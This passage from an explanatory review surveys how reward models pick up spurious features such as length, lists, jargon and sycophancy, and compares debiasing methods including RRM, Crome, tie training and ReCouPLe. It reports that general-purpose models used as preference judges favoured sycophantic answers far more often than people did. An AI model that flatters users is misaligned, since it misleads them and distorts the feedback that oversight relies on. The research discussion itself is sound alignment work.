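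Some answers can't be edited sensibly. One answer in Reber and colleagues' data was a question about whether the user wanted to fold clothes to the same size. It had no sentiment, so after two rewrites it referred to clothes that were "annoyingly the same size". The team dealt with this by reading samples and using only datasets in which the feature made sense. If a pair has no valid edit, *DynaCF* gives it a sensitivity of zero, which treats an untested preference as stable.

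### Five features, rated by people and models

Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting to compare reward models with people. They studied five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Vague answers touch on many points without giving detail on any.

For length, structure and jargon, the team took 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated 100 questions that express an opinion. For vagueness, they used 78 questions that people had written about language-processing research and generated 22 more. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to increase the feature, then rewrote it again to reduce the feature.

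Three people judged each pair and could declare a tie. The team recruited 300 online participants for each feature except vagueness. Three of the authors judged the vagueness pairs because the questions needed expertise. After the team dropped ties and split votes, 85 to 98 pairs per feature remained. Four open reward models, all trained on the same Skywork preference data, scored the same pairs.

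The study uses two measures:

- *Skew* is the share of pairs in which a reward model scores the amplified version higher.
- *Miscalibration* is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority choose different versions.

| Feature | Reward models favour the amplified version | People favour the amplified version | Reward models and people disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | 13–15% |
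| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Substantially |
| Sycophancy | Somewhat less often than people | About 50% | 40.6% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often | Over 50% |

Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Guessing would give 50%.

The low disagreement rate for structure shows that reward models favor lists, as people do, but not that they can distinguish when a list helps. People chose the list about 90% of the time, so a rule that always picked the list would disagree with them on only about 10% of pairs, a lower rate than the reward models had.

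Reward models favoured jargon in 47.5% of pairs, and people did in 20.9%. If their choices were otherwise unrelated, they would disagree on about 49% of pairs. They actually disagreed on over 50%, so the reward models were apparently no better than chance at predicting which jargon-heavy answers people would prefer.

When asked to choose between the versions, three general-purpose models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the sycophantic one about 75–85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time. The reward models did not show this preference, so sycophancy may be a greater risk when a general-purpose model supplies the preference labels.

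### Did the reward models learn this from their training data?

Bharadwaj and colleagues next measured how strongly the difference in each feature correlated with choices on the edited pairs. The average correlation across the five features was −0.12 for people, who slightly disfavoured the features, and +0.36 for reward models, which favoured them.

To look for the source, the team examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When only one answer had a list or similar structure, it was the chosen answer 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%.

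Jargon is the clearest case here of the difference between co-occurrence and dependence. In the training data, jargon appeared slightly more often in winning answers than in losing ones. But when GPT-4o added jargon to an answer, people chose that version only 20.9% of the time. Perhaps jargon often appears in answers that are better for other reasons. The two datasets also had different raters and questions, which could explain part of the contrast.

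Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models may amplify small imbalances in their training data. The percentages alone are weaker evidence of this than they appear, because skew doesn't measure the size of the reward gap. Suppose people value a list at +0.6, so each person picks it 65% of the time. A reward model that learned this value perfectly would score the list higher in every pair, so its skew would be 100% even though it hadn't exaggerated people's preference.

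That argument can't explain the result for length. An accurate reward model would show the same preference as people, only more strongly, but reward models usually chose the longer version while people usually chose the shorter one.

### What can 100 pairs and three votes show?

With about 90 pairs per feature, a percentage near 50% has a margin of error of roughly ten points. The gap between 60.1% and 33.7% for length is too large to be chance, but people's rate of about 50% for sycophancy could reflect anything from a mild dislike of flattery to a mild liking for it. The four reward models judged the same pairs and learned from the same data, so they provide less evidence than four independent tests would.

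Majority voting reduces noise but leaves a lot of it. Suppose each rater has a 65% chance of choosing the version that most people would prefer. A majority of three will choose that version only 72% of the time, so a reward model that always picked it would disagree with the recorded majority on 28% of pairs.

Some of the reward models' "errors" on length and sycophancy must be noise in the raters' votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75%. Agreement was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, compared with 80.7% for structure and 85.7% for vagueness. The option to declare a tie lowers these figures somewhat, but there is little sign of consensus on individual pairs for length or sycophancy.

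The edits may also have changed more than the intended feature. In the paper's example of vagueness, the specific answer is ordinary prose, while the vague one is a series of headed points. Reward models give structured answers higher scores, so they may have scored the vague answer higher partly because of its layout. Rewriting twice doesn't correct for this if GPT-4o tends to add headings when it makes an answer vaguer and remove them when it makes one more specific. Another weakness is that the authors judged vagueness themselves, knowing what the study was about.

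The appendix prints the same instruction for removing structure as it does for sycophancy, which is to remove agreeable language. This may just be a printing error. If GPT-4o did receive that instruction, the less structured versions weren't made in the way the paper describes.

### Training on the edited answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models by fine-tuning them on new pairs. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and kept the original label, so the answer with the feature always loses. This gave 500 to 1,000 new pairs per feature. For structure and jargon, they also added some ordinary examples to the fine-tuning data.

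| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The average difference between reward models' skew and people's skew halved, from 20.5 to 10.0 points, but average disagreement fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from chance.

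It makes sense that the method didn't help with structure. The new pairs train a reward model to reject lists, but people like lists, and the reward models already chose them about as often as people did. The pairs include no examples in which a list is rightly preferred, so a reward model can't learn from them when to prefer one.

Adding a feature can also improve the rejected answer so much that the old label becomes wrong. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses a similar method and checks for this by having a model judge compare the chosen answer with the edited one. The pair stays in the training set only if the chosen answer is still better in substance.

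In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of correcting five reward models. Fine-tuning on edited pairs raised the models' average accuracy on a test of resistance to superficial features only slightly, from 52.5% to 54.5%, and made one of the five worse.

We also need to check that a corrected reward model still responds to features that should affect its scores, because a model that gave every answer the same score would also be unaffected by jargon. Yang and colleagues tested this by changing correct final answers in maths solutions to wrong ones and vice versa. When they corrected a wrong answer, their reward model's score rose by an average of 0.77, more than any of the alternatives they tested. But reward models can use different scales, so the share of scores that move in the right direction is a fairer comparison than the average change.

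### Keeping the answers and changing the prompt

The opposite experiment keeps both answers the same and changes the prompt. Mao and colleagues used random prompts, and neither answer suited most of them. A better test needs two prompts that both answers fit, with a different answer being better for each prompt.

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduces such a test, called Reasonable Preference Reversal. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first answer covers nutrition and history, and the second covers the economics of the pizza industry. The first should be preferred if the user wants verified nutritional facts and historical data, and the second if the user wants to know about the effect on the food industry.

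The added context is either a *criterion*, which is a sentence stating what matters, or a *scenario*, which describes the user's situation, such as a student writing for a nutrition class. With a scenario, the model has to infer what matters. The data contain 10,167 cases for training and 1,000 for testing. Each pair of answers appears twice, with different contexts and opposite labels, so a model that ignores the context should score about 50%.

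| Model | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM, 13 billion parameters | 52.3% | 87.6% | 77.3% |
| Mistral reward model, 7 billion parameters | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Mistral reward model after training on this kind of data | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |

Reward models can use context when it determines which answer is preferred. Their scores were lower for scenarios, where they had to infer what the user would value.

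The test doesn't measure how often real preferences reverse, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the answers to fit the criteria and then discarded cases in which the preference didn't reverse clearly. The team's blind judgments matched the labels in 97 of 100 cases with criteria and 95 of 100 with scenarios, so the labels are good, but the cases are deliberately easy to judge.

Results on ordinary comparisons were less encouraging. Pitis and colleagues took 1,000 human choices from Chatbot Arena and added a context saying that the user wanted *bad* answers, which should have reversed most preferences. UltraRM matched the human choices 77.1% of the time without this context and still did so 71.9% of the time with it, while GPT-4 Turbo's rate fell from 72.0% to 39.3%. UltraRM's high score on the pizza-style cases therefore doesn't show that it follows context when the context conflicts with the qualities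 it usually rewards.

People's judgments also depend on context that the query leaves out. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) supplemented vague queries with follow-up questions and answers that gave details such as what the user wanted. This raised agreement between evaluators by 3 to 10 percentage points and sometimes changed which of two models they preferred. Some of the apparent noise in preference labels may therefore come from raters imagining different users.

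### Has the model understood the context?

A change in the score doesn't prove that a model responded to the right part of the context. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, studied reward models that receive a user's earlier choices along with the prompt. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on those choices so that they described a user with the opposite tastes. The swap changed only about 14% of the predictions that had been correct.

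The models did use the examples. On one dataset, including them raised one model's accuracy during training from 48% to 97%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models picked up other clues, such as the kinds of questions the user had asked. That would be the same problem as with Ana and Ben, where the choice of questions reveals the rater's tastes.

Rewording a prompt can also change a ranking when it shouldn't. *RMGAP* tests this by giving each prompt two paraphrases. The best conventional reward model ranked the four answers in the same order for all three wordings only 58% of the time. A large language model that ranked all four answers at once had almost the same pairwise accuracy, about 70%, but kept the same order only 16% of the time. Without the paraphrases, we might have mistaken some of this instability for sensitivity to what the user wants.

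Accuracy on pairs also makes the task look easier than it is. In *RMGAP*, the best model picked the right answer out of four only 49% of the time, though a model that ignored the prompt would score 25%. Language models wrote all the prompts and answers, and *RMGAP* notes that results might differ with human writing.

### Which experiment reveals which part?

We can write any reward as

r(x, y) = f(x) + g(y) + h(x, y)

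where f depends on the prompt alone, g on the answer alone, and h on how the two interact. If we edit answer y⁰ into y¹ and keep the prompt, the reward changes by

g(y¹) − g(y⁰) + h(x, y¹) − h(x, y⁰)

Rewriting only one feature of an answer shows whether the preference for a given prompt depends on that feature. The resulting change in preference includes both the part of the feature's effect that is the same for every prompt and the part that varies with the prompt, so one edit can't separate them.

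If we keep answers y₁ and y₂ and change the prompt from x to x′, the reward gap changes by

[h(x′, y₁) − h(x′, y₂)] − [h(x, y₁) − h(x, y₂)]

Both f and g have cancelled, so any change in the gap must come from the prompt-dependent part. But we can't tell from the experiment which feature of the answers is responsible. The answers' features may still matter a great deal even if the gap stays the same. For example, a polite answer might beat an insulting one by 3 points under both prompts.

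Which of two answers wins depends on the gap between their scores. In the demographic test from *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, changing the person in the prompt from black to white raised the reward model's scores by 0.331 for answers written for the version about a white person and by 0.153 for answers written for the version about a black person. The average increase, about 0.24, cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so only the difference of about 0.18 can affect which answer wins.

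To measure both a feature's average effect and how much the prompt changes it, we have to combine the experiments and test the same edit under several prompts. Suppose one user wants advice about two medicines to pin inside a cabinet, and another wants the same advice to read to a relative over the phone. An editor writes the advice once with bullets and once in paragraphs, and raters judge both versions for both users. If the effect of bullets is +0.9 for the cabinet and −0.3 for the phone call, the average effect is +0.3, and the prompt moves it by 0.6 in either direction. As with conciseness, the average would change if more people wanted to read the advice aloud. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested each pair with only one question, so we can't use their 90% figure for lists to work out how much people would still like lists in advice meant for a phone call.

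## Does training on swapped, edited or tied answers remove unwanted reliance?

If an edit shows that a reward model relies on bullet points, training on the same edit might remove that reliance. Researchers first tried this on text classifiers. In 2020, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked crowdworkers to change a labelled text as little as possible so that a different label became correct. A classifier trained on both versions should learn which words matter, because the rest of the text stays the same while the label changes.

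The results were mixed, and Joshi and He (2021) explain why in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. In one example, a lady stands next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. This implies a second sentence, "the two children are eating something". A worker can make the second sentence contradict the first by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every worker changes the verb, the number stays the same in both versions even though their labels differ. The classifier then learns to ignore numbers as if they were a spurious feature.

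Joshi and He trained classifiers on 1,400 texts, half originals and half edits of a single kind. A classifier trained on edits that inserted words correctly classified 79.3% of new texts with insertions, but only 55.0% of texts in which the edit changed a negation. A classifier trained on 1,400 unedited texts scored 74.9% and 69.3% on the same two tests. Using more kinds of edit improved accuracy on a different dataset, even when the number of texts stayed the same.

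Sentences containing a negation were already more likely to be contradictions, and the workers' edits also strengthened this shortcut. On sentences that contained a negation but were not contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3% with unedited training texts to 55.7% with edited ones. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, likewise found that adding edited texts was no better than adding a similar number of unedited ones.

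Joshi and He distinguish edits that change the correct label from edits that leave it unchanged. Training on the first kind makes a model more sensitive to features that matter, while training on the second makes it less sensitive to features that don't. Developers of reward models have tried both kinds.

### Borrowing answers from other prompts

RRM, the method of Liu and colleagues, creates new pairs without editing any text. It borrows answers from other prompts and labels the resulting pairs by three rules:

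1. If both answers belong to the prompt, the original label stands.
2. If only one answer belongs to the prompt, that answer wins.
3. If neither belongs to the prompt, the pair is a tie.

Suppose a dataset has one prompt about the two medicines, one about French verbs and one about packing for a trip, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. For the medicines prompt, the six answers form 15 pairs. One is the original comparison, and in eight others an answer about medicines beats an answer borrowed from the other prompts. In the remaining six, both answers are borrowed and the label is a tie. A bulleted packing list therefore loses to both medicines answers and ties with the explanation of French verbs. Because answers are borrowed at random, bullets and stock phrases should be about as common among the losers of the new pairs as among the winners.

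This gives 14 new pairs for every original one, most of them very easy. Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of the new pairs and kept only those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. Together with the 700,000 original pairs, this made a training set of 2.4 million.

RRM raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.61% to 84.15%. When the reward models chose the best of 64 answers, the length-controlled win rate rose from 40.5% to 62.8%, and the average answer shrank from 2,992 to 1,770 characters. For policies trained with DPO on labels from the two reward models, the length-controlled win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. Their raw win rate rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%, while their answers became almost 30% shorter.

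Liu and colleagues also planted an artifact by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen answers in the training data. They then generated 8 or 64 new answers to each test prompt, added the phrase to a random 5% to 50% of them, and used each reward model to select the best one. RRM selected answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did.

### Fewer artifacts, or more attention to relevance?

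According to Liu and colleagues' second proposition, a reward model trained on the enlarged dataset has no causal link from artifact to preference. But a reward model can follow all three rules and still reward length. For example, it could give irrelevant answers, including borrowed ones, a score of 0, and relevant answers a score of 5 plus 0.5 for each hundred words. It would then predict that relevant answers beat borrowed ones more than 99% of the time and that borrowed answers tie with each other. But between two relevant answers that differ only in length, it would predict that one with 200 extra words wins 73% of the time. If raters in the original data chose longer answers that often, this reward model fits every kind of pair.

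The rules therefore can't guarantee that training will eliminate reliance on length. That reliance may still shrink, because reducing the weight on length everywhere could be easier for a network to learn than rewarding it only in relevant answers. The filter probably helps too. It keeps a borrowed answer as a loser only when the ordinary model gave the relevant answer less than an 80% chance of winning, and some of those borrowed answers presumably did well because they were long or neatly formatted. The shorter answers and the planted-phrase test are good evidence that RRM reduces reliance on such features.

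Some of the improvement on RewardBench probably comes simply from training on answers like those in the test. The benchmark's Chat Hard category includes pairs in which the worse answer looks good but responds to a different prompt, and the second rule trains a reward model to reject such answers. Accuracy in this category rose from 51.5% to 65.6%.

Liu and colleagues also trained a version without the ties. The length-controlled win rate of the resulting DPO policy fell only from 52.5% to 51.7%, the average length stayed the same, and the score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, rose from 8.31 to 8.44. This is surprising if the aim is to remove artifacts, because the ties are the most direct training against judging by style alone. Most of the benefit evidently came from pairs in which a relevant answer beats an irrelevant one.

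No rater has judged any of the new pairs. Liu and colleagues assume that a rejected answer is still acceptable for its own prompt, because a language model usually wrote it in response to that prompt. This assumption is doubtful for dangerous requests. If a user asks how to make a weapon and the rejected answer gives instructions, a refusal borrowed from another dangerous prompt would be a better reply, but the second rule labels the instructions as the preferred answer. RRM's accuracy on safety questions rose in Liu and colleagues' own test, but fell sharply in Lu and colleagues' comparison with CARP.

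### Editing the qualities that should count

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combine edits with borrowed prompts. Their method, Crome, has four steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the qualities that matter for an answer, such as factual accuracy.
2. Gemini rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of these respects. The better version wins the new pair.
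3. The team attaches an unrelated question to some pairs, both original and rewritten, and labels them as ties.
4. The team keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

For the medicines question, Gemini might replace a safe dose with a dangerous one, and the original answer would be labelled as better. The rewrite may also be shorter, so a reward model could learn from this pair to favour longer answers. The training data therefore also includes the same two texts as answers to a question about French verbs. They still differ in length, but they are labelled a tie because neither helps the person asking.

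Bharadwaj and colleagues had to name the features they wanted to discourage before adding them to losing answers. Srivastava and colleagues needed only a list of good qualities for their method, Crome. The next table compares Crome's RewardBench accuracy with that of RRM, which Liu and colleagues developed. Both teams started from the same 9-billion-parameter model, but Srivastava and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback alone, while Liu and colleagues used a mixture of datasets.

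| Team and method | All questions | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, ordinary training | 80.6% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 94.6% |
| Liu and colleagues, RRM | 84.2% | 65.6% | 83.9% | 90.6% |
| Srivastava and colleagues, ordinary training | 81.2% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| Srivastava and colleagues, RRM | 82.5% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Srivastava and colleagues, Crome | 87.8% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

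In Liu and colleagues' results, RRM improved safety but harmed reasoning, which they suggest is because artifacts matter less in maths and coding. In Srivastava and colleagues' version, RRM improved reasoning and harmed safety, so these effects seem to depend on the training data. RRM's overall benefit is more robust. It raised average accuracy over ordinary training in all six set-ups that Srivastava and colleagues tested, which covered three base models and two kinds of reward model.

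Crome's average was also higher than RRM's in all six set-ups, by 1.1 to 5.5 points, but Crome scored lower than RRM on Chat Hard in three of them. Crome has no pairs in which a relevant answer beats a borrowed one, so the lower Chat Hard scores fit the idea that RRM partly teaches relevance.

The team also tested the reward models on reWordBench, which changes RewardBench's questions in ways that shouldn't affect the ranking, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. Crome did better than the alternatives on 21 of 23 kinds of change. But Crome's accuracy was 19.8% lower than on the original questions, and RRM's was 21.5% lower. Most of Crome's advantage on the altered questions therefore came from its higher accuracy on the original ones.

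Ties made more difference in Crome than in RRM. A version with edited pairs and no ties did worse than every version with ties. This makes sense because edits to quality often change length or style too, and without ties nothing in the new pairs discourages the reward model from learning those changes.

### How much depends on the editing model?

Crome needs no knowledge of spurious features, as Srivastava and colleagues emphasise, but it does need Gemini to list the good qualities, and in effect it treats anything missing from that list as spurious. If the list includes a confident tone, Crome will train the reward model to favour it. The reward model can learn to favour kindness only from the original labels if the list leaves it out, which is a milder version of the problem that Joshi and He found with incomplete edits. Crome also depends on Gemini to identify the better version of an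 answer correctly. An attempt to make the medicines answer more accurate could introduce a new error, and Crome would then train the reward model to prefer the answer with the error.

When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with a smaller open model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, Crome's average accuracy was 85.2% and its lead over RRM shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6. They take the remaining lead as a sign that the causal method matters, and not just the editing model's knowledge. This isn't conclusive, because Gemma still has three times as many parameters as the reward model, and each edit passes on some of Gemma's judgement about quality. A better test would have Gemma label an equal number of ordinary pairs instead.

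The paper also proves that, in a simplified setting, the error in the learned reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features, so many unknown artifacts add little error. The proof assumes that changing a good quality never changes a spurious feature. But the paper notes elsewhere that making an answer clearer can change its length, and gives this as one reason for using ties.

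### Why a tie affects only the unwanted feature

RRM and Crome create ties by choosing a prompt that neither answer suits. Moya and colleagues propose ties between answers that both suit the prompt and are equally good, but differ in features that shouldn't matter. The developer flips a coin to decide which answer to label as the winner, then adds the pair to ordinary DPO training.

Suppose an editor writes the advice about the medicines once with bullets and once in paragraphs, using the same words. Both versions are equally accurate, so training on a preference label chosen by coin flip can change only how much weight the model gives to bullets.

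Suppose the model scores the bulleted version 2 points higher. If the coin flip favors bullets, training raises their value with a strength of 1 − σ(2), or 0.12. If it favors paragraphs, training lowers the value of bullets with a strength of 0.88. On average, the value of bullets falls with a strength of (0.88 − 0.12)/2, or 0.38. If the model had scored the two versions equally, the two effects would cancel.

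In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues derive the general formula for their simplified policy. The average gradient on the spurious weights is

(β/2) · tanh(m/2) · d

where m is the model's reward gap for the tie, d is the difference in spurious features, and β is the strength of DPO's penalty. The gradient on the core weights is zero. The factor tanh(m/2) is 0.10 for a gap of 0.2, 0.76 for a gap of 2, and almost 1 for a gap of 6. Ties therefore have the strongest effect when the model has a strong preference between answers that should be equal.

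Ties reduce reliance on a feature without eliminating it. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 65% of the time. A reward model trained on these labels gives the longer answer a bonus of log(65/35), or 0.62. If the developer adds an equal number of tied pairs with the same difference in length and picks their winners by coin flip, the longer answer wins 57.5% of all pairs and the bonus falls to 0.30. With ten ties for every ordinary pair, it falls to 0.05.

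The raters in this example did prefer longer answers, but the ties override that preference because the developer has decided it shouldn't count. Moya and colleagues' theory assumes that spurious features never affect people's choices, which avoids this conflict, but the method works the same way whether or not the assumption is true.

Labelling the ties at random is important. Moya and colleagues warn that always making the same version win would introduce a new bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues risk this by always making the answer with the added feature lose. *Style-Debiased DPO* deliberately does something similar, aiming to introduce exactly enough bias to cancel the bias in the ordinary pairs. This can remove an average bias that random ties leave in place, but it requires an extra assumption that random ties don't.

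### Hotels with irrelevant details

In the hotel experiment, after ordinary DPO training, the language model still relied on irrelevant details, such as building age, that correlated with quality in the training data. Moya and colleagues then trained it on a mixture in which 70% of the pairs were ties.

| Relation between irrelevant details and quality | Ordinary training | With ties |
|---|---|---|
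| Same as in training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| None | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| Reversed | 64.2% | 86.7% |

The improvement is large, but accuracy in the last column is lowest in the middle row, which is odd. A model that ignored the irrelevant details should do about equally well in all three rows. If it still relied on them, it should do worst in the last row, and if training on ties had overcorrected, it should do worst in the first. Perhaps the three sets of hotels weren't equally difficult to compare.

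A formula scores each hotel, so the researchers could choose ties between hotels with nearly equal scores and very different irrelevant details. *Selective Tie Learning* uses a later version of the task, in which each tie compares a hotel with a copy that differs only in irrelevant details, so their scores are identical. In one example, the original is a "Standard" hotel with 130 employees in a 19-year-old building, and the copy is a "Budget" hotel with 46 employees in a 41-year-old building. Both cost $101, have the same star rating and are equally far from the convention center, so the formula scores them equally, although a real traveller might prefer one.

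Developers can't check answers against a formula, so they need another way to find ties. If they know the unwanted feature, they can edit it directly. If they suspect a few features, such as wordiness and formatting, they can vary each one while preserving the content. For developers who have no candidates, Moya and colleagues suggest borrowing answers from other prompts, as RRM does. Roughly equal answers can work too, but building ties at scale remains an open problem.

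Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO can also make models worse at translation and summarisation, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. They avoided the problem with versions of DPO that treat a tie as a third possible outcome with its own probability. Two equally good translations may differ in ways that matter, for example if one is more accurate and the other more fluent. Choosing at random which one to label as preferred could then weaken preferences that the developer wants to keep.

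### Choosing the most useful ties

The gradient formula implies that training on a tie changes nothing on average if the model already gives both answers the same score. *Selective Tie Learning* therefore starts with a model trained on the ordinary pairs and uses it to choose ties from a pool.

The more precise of its two methods estimates each tie's *influence*, which is how much a small amount of training on that tie would reduce reliance on spurious features. The estimate accounts for how the other weights would adjust. Influence can be negative, because reducing the weight on one spurious feature can increase reliance overall. In a simulation with 20 features, Moya and colleagues checked these predictions by adding one tie at a time and retraining. The predicted direction was correct for 99.8% of ties.

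Calculating influence for a language model takes a lot of compute. The method that needs less compute picks the ties with the largest reward gaps in either direction. If the differences between tied answers follow a suitable normal distribution, a tie's expected influence is proportional to m · tanh(m/2), where m is the reward gap. A tie with a gap of 2 then has about 76 times the expected influence of a tie with a gap of 0.2.

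The researchers tested both methods on the later version of the hotel task and on a dataset of safe and unsafe answers. In the second task, the safe answer always won, and they inserted small blue diamond emojis that usually appeared more often in the safe answer. They made ties by pairing the safe answer with a copy that had no diamonds. At test time, they reversed the correlations.

With 500 ties chosen by reward gap, accuracy was 92.1% on the hotel task and 68.4% on the emoji task. With 500 random ties, it was 74.6% and 59.3%. On the hotel task, 300 selected ties worked better than 750 random ones. Choosing ties by reward gap takes less compute than choosing them by influence, and it did about as well on the hotel task and better on the emoji task.

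High accuracy under reversed correlations could be misleading, because a model that had learned to favour hotels with *small* lobbies would also do well. In the simulation with 20 features, the researchers therefore also tested the model when the spurious features carried no information. Accuracy was 71.0% without ties, 77.1% with 100 random ties and 80.2% with 100 selected ones, so the selected ties weren't simply reversing the shortcut. On familiar data, accuracy fell slightly, from 86.0% without ties to 84.2% with all 500, as expected if the spurious features help to predict quality there.

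Selection shortens training, but the developer still has to make a full pool of ties to choose from. Selection could also be risky when some of the ties are mistakes. Suppose the editor who turns bullets into paragraphs accidentally leaves out a warning in one pair out of 20. A good reward model will score the complete version much higher, so the method will select that pair among the first, and training on it will teach the model to give the warning less weight. The experiments don't test this risk, because the researchers could edit the spurious features without affecting the rest of the answer.

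### Using the rater's reasons

Raters could also tell us which feature mattered to them. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to train robots. Suppose every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the rater always prefers the robot to pick up the large red one. We can't tell from these choices whether size or colour matters to the rater, unless the rater adds a reason such as "because it picks up the large box".

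ReCouPLe turns each reason into a direction in the space where the model represents the robot's movements, then splits the reward for a movement into a part along this direction and a remainder. Suppose the chosen movement gets 1.6 from the first part and 0.6 from the remainder, while the rejected one gets 0.8 and 1.2. The totals are 2.2 and 2.0, so an ordinary model would already predict the right choice. ReCouPLe trains the first part, where the gap is 0.8, to predict the choice by itself. The stricter of its two versions also penalises the squared gap in the remainder, here 0.36. The looser version only encourages the first gap to be larger than the second.

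In simulated tasks, a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube was always the same colour during training, and the researchers swapped the colours for the test. In one experiment, a model trained on two tasks without reasons predicted the right choice for the picking task 60% of the time. Adding the reasons as an extra training target raised this to only 62%, whereas the strict version of ReCouPLe reached 82%, or 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason.

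The differences were larger when the models learned from images. An ordinary model trained on the picking task alone was right only 17% of the time after the colours changed, so it was mostly choosing by colour. Training on four tasks without reasons raised this to 53%, probably because the larger cube was red in some tasks and blue in others. With ReCouPLe, accuracy on the same four tasks reached 96%. But in the four-task experiment without images, ReCouPLe's strict version was less accurate on the pulling task than training without reasons, at 86% compared with 91%.

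A program, not a person, gave the reasons in these experiments. It chose the movement with the larger cube and gave the reason "the cube is larger", so the reason was always true and complete. In separate tasks with several possible reasons, the program picked reasons according to how much each had contributed to the choice. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that reasons from people may be noisy or costly to collect.

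The reasons real raters give may also be wrong. Nisbett and Wilson's students misjudged what had influenced their ratings. Suppose a rater chooses the long answer about the medicines because of its confident tone, but explains that it was more accurate. ReCouPLe would then train the direction for "accurate" to explain a choice that depended on tone. The model could learn to represent confident answers as accurate, which would be harder to notice than an ordinary bonus for confidence.

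### What each method has to assume

All of these methods add information that the original preference labels lack. The information comes from a rule, a language model, an editor or the rater, and it determines which features the training treats as spurious.

| Method | What it must know or assume about spurious features | When the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that change the label (Joshi and He) | The edits cover every feature that should matter | Workers always change the verb and never the number |
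| RRM (Liu and colleagues) | Features that don't depend on the prompt are spurious, and any answer to the prompt beats a borrowed one | Dangerous instructions beat a borrowed refusal |
| Adding features to losing answers (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | The developer can name the unwanted features, and an answer with more of them should still lose | The added list makes the losing answer better |
| Crome (Srivastava and colleagues) | A language model can list the good qualities and tell which version has more of them | The list includes a confident tone or leaves out kindness |
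| Tie training (Moya and colleagues) | Someone can find answers that are equally good, so that the remaining differences are spurious | Travellers do care about the age of a hotel |
| *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya and colleagues) | As for tie training, and a large reward gap comes from spurious features | The gap comes from a warning that the editor left out |
| ReCouPLe (Hwang and colleagues) | The rater's reason is correct, and features unrelated to it had little or no influence on the choice | The rater credits accuracy for the effect of tone |

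## Which parts of a preference should alignment keep?

Every method for removing unwanted reliance needs someone to decide which features shouldn't count. There are at least five rules for deciding. A developer could keep only the part of a preference that changes with the prompt, keep whatever people respond to, keep what they would endorse if they knew more, follow a written standard, or keep different parts for different users. We can compare these rules on six cases: refusing a dangerous request, honesty, correct grammar, length, flattery and bullet points.

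### Keeping only what changes with the prompt

Mao and colleagues want a reward model to learn large prompt-dependent reward gaps between answers and small prompt-free ones, because they regard a strong preference that doesn't depend on the question as prejudice. Their best argument is that a reward model may otherwise choose wrongly when the same answers appear with a different prompt. Different pairs in a preference dataset usually contain different answers, so the model can fit the labels by learning about the answers alone, and nothing in training corrects this.

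In principle, this rule handles refusals well. "I can't help with that" is a good reply to a request for weapon instructions and a bad reply to a request for a recipe, so its value depends on the prompt. Lu and colleagues needed a safety exception in CARP only because they measured how closely an answer matches the prompt, rather than whether its value depends on the prompt.

The rule works badly for honesty and correct grammar, which people want almost everywhere. Suppose correct grammar is worth +1 on 95% of prompts and −1 on the other 5%, where the user wants dialogue in broken English. The average is +0.9. Subtracting that average leaves correct grammar worth only +0.1 in a business letter and −1.9 in the dialogue. A reward model that kept only this remainder would barely penalise mistakes in the letter.

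The calculation measures how a preference changes between prompts, not the reasons for it. A defender could argue that the value of grammar does depend on the prompt, since a request for a business letter is itself a reason to write correctly. They may be right, but the calculation wouldn't capture that reason. The developer could add separate rewards for honesty and grammar. This would work, but what is kept would then depend on the developer's list of virtues.

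### Matching what people respond to

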